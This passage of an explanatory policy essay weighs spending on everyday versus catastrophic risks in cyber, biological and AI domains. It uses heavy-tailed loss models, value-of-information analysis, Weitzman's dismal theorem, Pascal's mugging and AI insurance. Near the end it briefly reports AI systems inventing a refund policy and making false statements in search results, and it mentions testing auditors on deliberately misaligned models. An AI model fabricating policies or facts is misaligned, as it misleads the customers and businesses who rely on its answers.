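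| α | Losses prevented by patching | Losses prevented by the restoration plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $50 million | $101 million |
| 1.0 | $50 million | $33 million |
| 1.5 | $50 million | $0.4 million |

The programmes are equally good when α is about 0.92. An estimate of α from 25 large events has a standard error of about 0.2, so analysts often could not tell which programme was better.

Even if the government knew that α was 0.7, it should not necessarily spend everything on the restoration plan. Suppose that doubling the plan's budget would cut losses in the highest band by only another 5%. The extra money would prevent about $25 million in losses, half as much as patching would. The best budget would then fund both, even though half of the harm is in the highest band.

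The example also assumes that patching works equally well at every severity. If patching stops ordinary criminals but not determined saboteurs, it may do nothing in the highest severity band. With an α of 0.7, it would then prevent about $25 million of harm instead of $50 million.

### Measures that serve both ends

Disease surveillance and basic health care probably come closest to addressing both present and catastrophic biological risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, and that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They assume it would also cut deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare by 20%, since doctors can detect an outbreak and treat patients whatever its origin. They assume it would cut the risk of extinction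 by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences.

Nobody has measured either of those effects on deliberate attacks. But the assumptions can be used to calculate how much less effective a measure can be against the largest events and still prevent the most harm there. If it is 20 times less effective against the largest events than against smaller ones, it prevents equal harm from both when the largest events account for 20 times as much expected harm. Expected harm grows that much over between four and five bands with an α of 0.7, and over between two and three with an α of 0.5.

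Other biological measures matter mainly in the worst cases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest contingency plans for turning a large part of the world economy to fighting a pandemic, which would be unnecessary in an ordinary outbreak. They also want more support for the treaty that bans biological weapons. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Tests that can identify an unknown germ would help in both ordinary outbreaks and catastrophes, whereas a vaccine against one familiar disease may save many lives but offer no protection against an engineered one. Such vaccines can still be worth funding. Smallpox eradication, for example, cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of people.

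The evidence on cyber defences is thinner, and nobody seems to have measured well whether faster patching reduces the largest losses as much as the ordinary ones. Verizon found that intruders exploited software flaws in 31% of breaches, so faster patching would probably prevent many everyday attacks. It should also help against malware that spreads through widely used programs, which causes a disproportionate share of the largest insurance claims. But a faulty update can spread damage, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Installing every fix everywhere immediately might therefore reduce small losses but increase the risk of a very large one, unless suppliers release updates in stages.

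Medicine provides a clearer case of a remedy that worked especially well on severe harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling confidential malpractice claims to find safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%, so the worst harms declined faster than the rest. Other medical advances probably contributed to these declines.

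### When a study is worth more than acting now

If two programmes look about equally good, finding out which is better may be worth more than choosing at once. Suppose analysts think α is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.5. In the cyber example, patching prevents $50 million in losses either way, and the restoration plan prevents an average of $51 million. A government that knew α could choose the plan in one case and patching in the other, and prevent an average of $76 million. Perfect information is therefore worth about $25 million a year.

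If the possible values were 0.5 and 0.7, the restoration plan would be the better choice in both cases. A study that distinguished between them would not help with this decision, however much it reduced the uncertainty.

A government that postponed both programmes for a year to wait for the study's results would lose about $50 million of protection, and would need two years of better choices to make up for it. It would do better to start patching during the study.

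*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies this reasoning to global catastrophes. It considers two options, which are tracking and redirecting asteroids for $7.5 billion and storing a year's food for everyone on Earth for $1.8 trillion. The stored food would help people survive a large asteroid or comet impact or a nuclear war, since both could ruin harvests.

If Barrett counts only asteroid impacts, tracking asteroids reduces the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as stockpiling food. When nuclear war is included, stockpiling reduces the risk about 2.5 times as much per dollar as tracking, but the probability of nuclear war is so uncertain that there is still a 20% chance that tracking is better. Perfect information would be worth up to $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. Real studies would be worth less because they would leave some uncertainty.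 Barrett presents these figures as illustrations, and the ranking doesn't account for the fact that few governments could afford the food.

Research on biological misuse costs little compared with the harm it could help prevent. Active Site's trial of novices cost $1.9 million. At the roughly $8 million per death used in GovAI's risk model, the trial would justify its cost if it improved policy enough to prevent about a quarter of one expected death. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise recommend more research before anyone spends large sums based on unreliable estimates. However, such research has little value if its results arrive too late to affect a decision.

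### The dismal theorem

Expected harm may be impossible to calculate if it depends mostly on events that no data cover. Weitzman (2009) called his mathematical version of this worry the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, but economists have to estimate the curve's spread from limited data. Because the spread might be larger than they estimate, they have to give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve would, so the tail of their forecast follows a power law. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer, and in the standard models its value rises exponentially as growth gets worse. An exponential rise eventually outpaces any fall that follows a power law, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no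 finite amount of data makes the expected value finite.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The answer then depends heavily on how much the society values its survival. In one of his examples, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its annual consumption would give up 83% of consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. If it valued survival at only 100 times annual consumption, the same formula would give 33%.

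Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, adds that Weitzman's assumptions lead to absurd conclusions, such as that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit.

Nordhaus also looked in economic history for tails fat enough to produce an infinite result. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and a separate set of 24 richer countries, he estimated tail exponents for economic collapses of between about 2.3 and 4.5. These exponents describe falls in output or consumption, so they are not comparable with α for deaths or dollar losses. In his simplified version of the theorem, the lowest exponent would produce an infinite result only if a standard measure of people's aversion to risk were at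 least 3.3, and Weitzman uses 2 in his examples.

That evidence is weaker for engineered epidemics or AI takeover, because the collapses in the data came mostly from wars and oil markets, and none was global. Weitzman argues that one cannot learn from such records how likely a much worse event is. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. His 2009 article named pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers to which the theorem might apply, although he considered climate change more worrying.

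Nordhaus's most useful reply for setting priorities is that an enormous expected loss does not necessarily justify heavy spending. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect policy, however much they add to the expected loss. He suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events to see whether the best policy keeps changing. Adding a seventh band to the six bands of cyber losses would double total expected harm when α is 0.7, but raise it by less than 0.1% when α is 1.5. With the heavier tail (α = 0.7), analysts would have to check whether any available programme still worked at that scale.

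### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Multiplying probability by harm can seem to let anyone justify any expense by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the cost of saving a year of life depend heavily on the size of the harm considered. They count extinction as the loss of about 10^16 years of life, because ten billion people might otherwise live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years. If $250 billion were spent on health systems over a century, they estimate that each year of life saved would cost between 12 cents and $1,600 through a lower risk of extinction, and between $250,000 and $2.5 million through fewer disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people.

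Most of that difference comes from people not yet born. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, the cost through a lower extinction risk rises to between $1,300 and $52,000 with their highest estimates of the risk, and to between $330,000 and $16 million with their lowest. They maintain that preventing the worst attacks is still a better investment than preventing small ones. That holds when the small attacks kill a handful of people, but with the lowest risk estimates, preventing disasters could be the better investment.

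Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection in general, but thinks it irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. He also warns against trusting confident reassurance. NASA managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches.

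This is a good argument for investigating a danger, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. For some hazards, an ordinary estimate of expected deaths is enough to guide that decision. A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. At $8 million per death, the expected loss is about $2.4 billion a year, without counting future generations.

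Governments also face several possible catastrophes at once. The American Economic Association, summarising work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, says that governments should consider them together, whereas cost-benefit studies typically treat each one separately. A society willing to give up a third of its consumption to remove any one of four dangers could not give up that much for all four. Governments can avoid this mistake by comparing how much harm each programme would prevent per dollar.

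### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The 2023 Nature editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from real problems and help technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

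The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such fall.

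These results are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They provide little evidence about grants, researchers' careers or legislators' time. A person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but an agency has to divide its budget between them. Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should address both despite limited resources, and Price thinks that scarce money favours a joint approach. They are right about measures that reduce both kinds of risk, but other measures still compete for money. A better test of the distraction claim would follow budgets over several years and check whether funding for present harms grew more slowly where concern about extinction rose.

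Campaigners worried about catastrophe may have their own reasons to discuss present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. But public support won this way might lead to laws on chatbots and employment that do little to prevent an epidemic or a takeover.

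### Hazards that give no signal

Funders may also favour work whose results are easiest to measure. An agency that fights fraud can report lower losses within a year. If α is 0.7 and there are 100 events a year, an agency that prepares for the highest severity band would wait about 40 years for an event that tested its preparations. A finance ministry that paid only for demonstrated results would choose the fraud agency, even if the other agency prevented twice as much harm.

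Analysts can introduce the same bias when they leave out whatever they cannot estimate well. Weitzman objects to treating a small, imprecise probability as zero. In Barrett's example, nuclear war is the most uncertain hazard, and leaving it out reverses the choice between asteroid tracking and food.

Favouring measurable hazards has some merit. People who fight fraud can find out what works and drop what doesn't, while a programme against a hazard with no record could waste money for decades. The lack of a record may also mean that there is no danger. These are reasons to begin with cheap measures and studies for such hazards, but not to spend nothing on them.

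Exercises can supply some of the missing feedback. A region can practise restoring its water supply without electricity, and a laboratory can measure how long it takes to identify an unfamiliar virus. Testing auditors on deliberately misaligned models serves the same purpose. These exercises measure readiness rather than the chance of a catastrophe, but they let an agency show progress before one happens.

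### How insurers treat thickening tails

Insurers cannot ignore rare events, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. Trout and colleagues examine whether companies will be able to insure AI agents. They find that ordinary incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, as an index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of use grew about 350% a year. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

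They think the worst losses are growing. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful death cases. But this does not prove that the tail is getting heavier, because the largest loss also tends to grow when there are more incidents. If α stays at 0.7 and incidents quadruple, the largest loss will typically be about seven times as big.

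A heavy tail undermines the usual way of making insurance safe, which is to sell more policies. With ten times as many claims and an α of 1.5, the largest claim is typically about five times as big, so tenfold premiums easily keep up. With an α of 0.7, it is about 27 times as big, which is more than premiums have grown, so growth makes the insurer less safe. Shared technology makes this worse, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of customers at once.

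Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Trout and colleagues consider this prudent but inadequate, since it leaves businesses unprotected. They want insurers to test AI systems directly and use the scores to set prices, because past claims go out of date too quickly. They also recommend pooling data on incidents and near misses. Several of them work for insurers, which would gain from a larger market. But their examples from anaesthesia and car safety suggest that insurers can help prevent harm when they have to pay for it.

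That incentive weakens for the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. An insurer whose liability is capped below $100 billion gains nothing by reducing a $500 billion disaster to a $100 billion one. For losses of that size, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual fund in which AI developers insure one another, bonds whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, and government guarantees. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up a mutual insurer and inspected one another's plants, and those that performed well paid lower premiums.

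Companies and their insurers already have reasons to pay for protection against everyday losses. An extra dollar of public money is therefore likely to prevent more harm if it goes towards losses that no private insurer will cover, as long as there is a workable way to reduce them.
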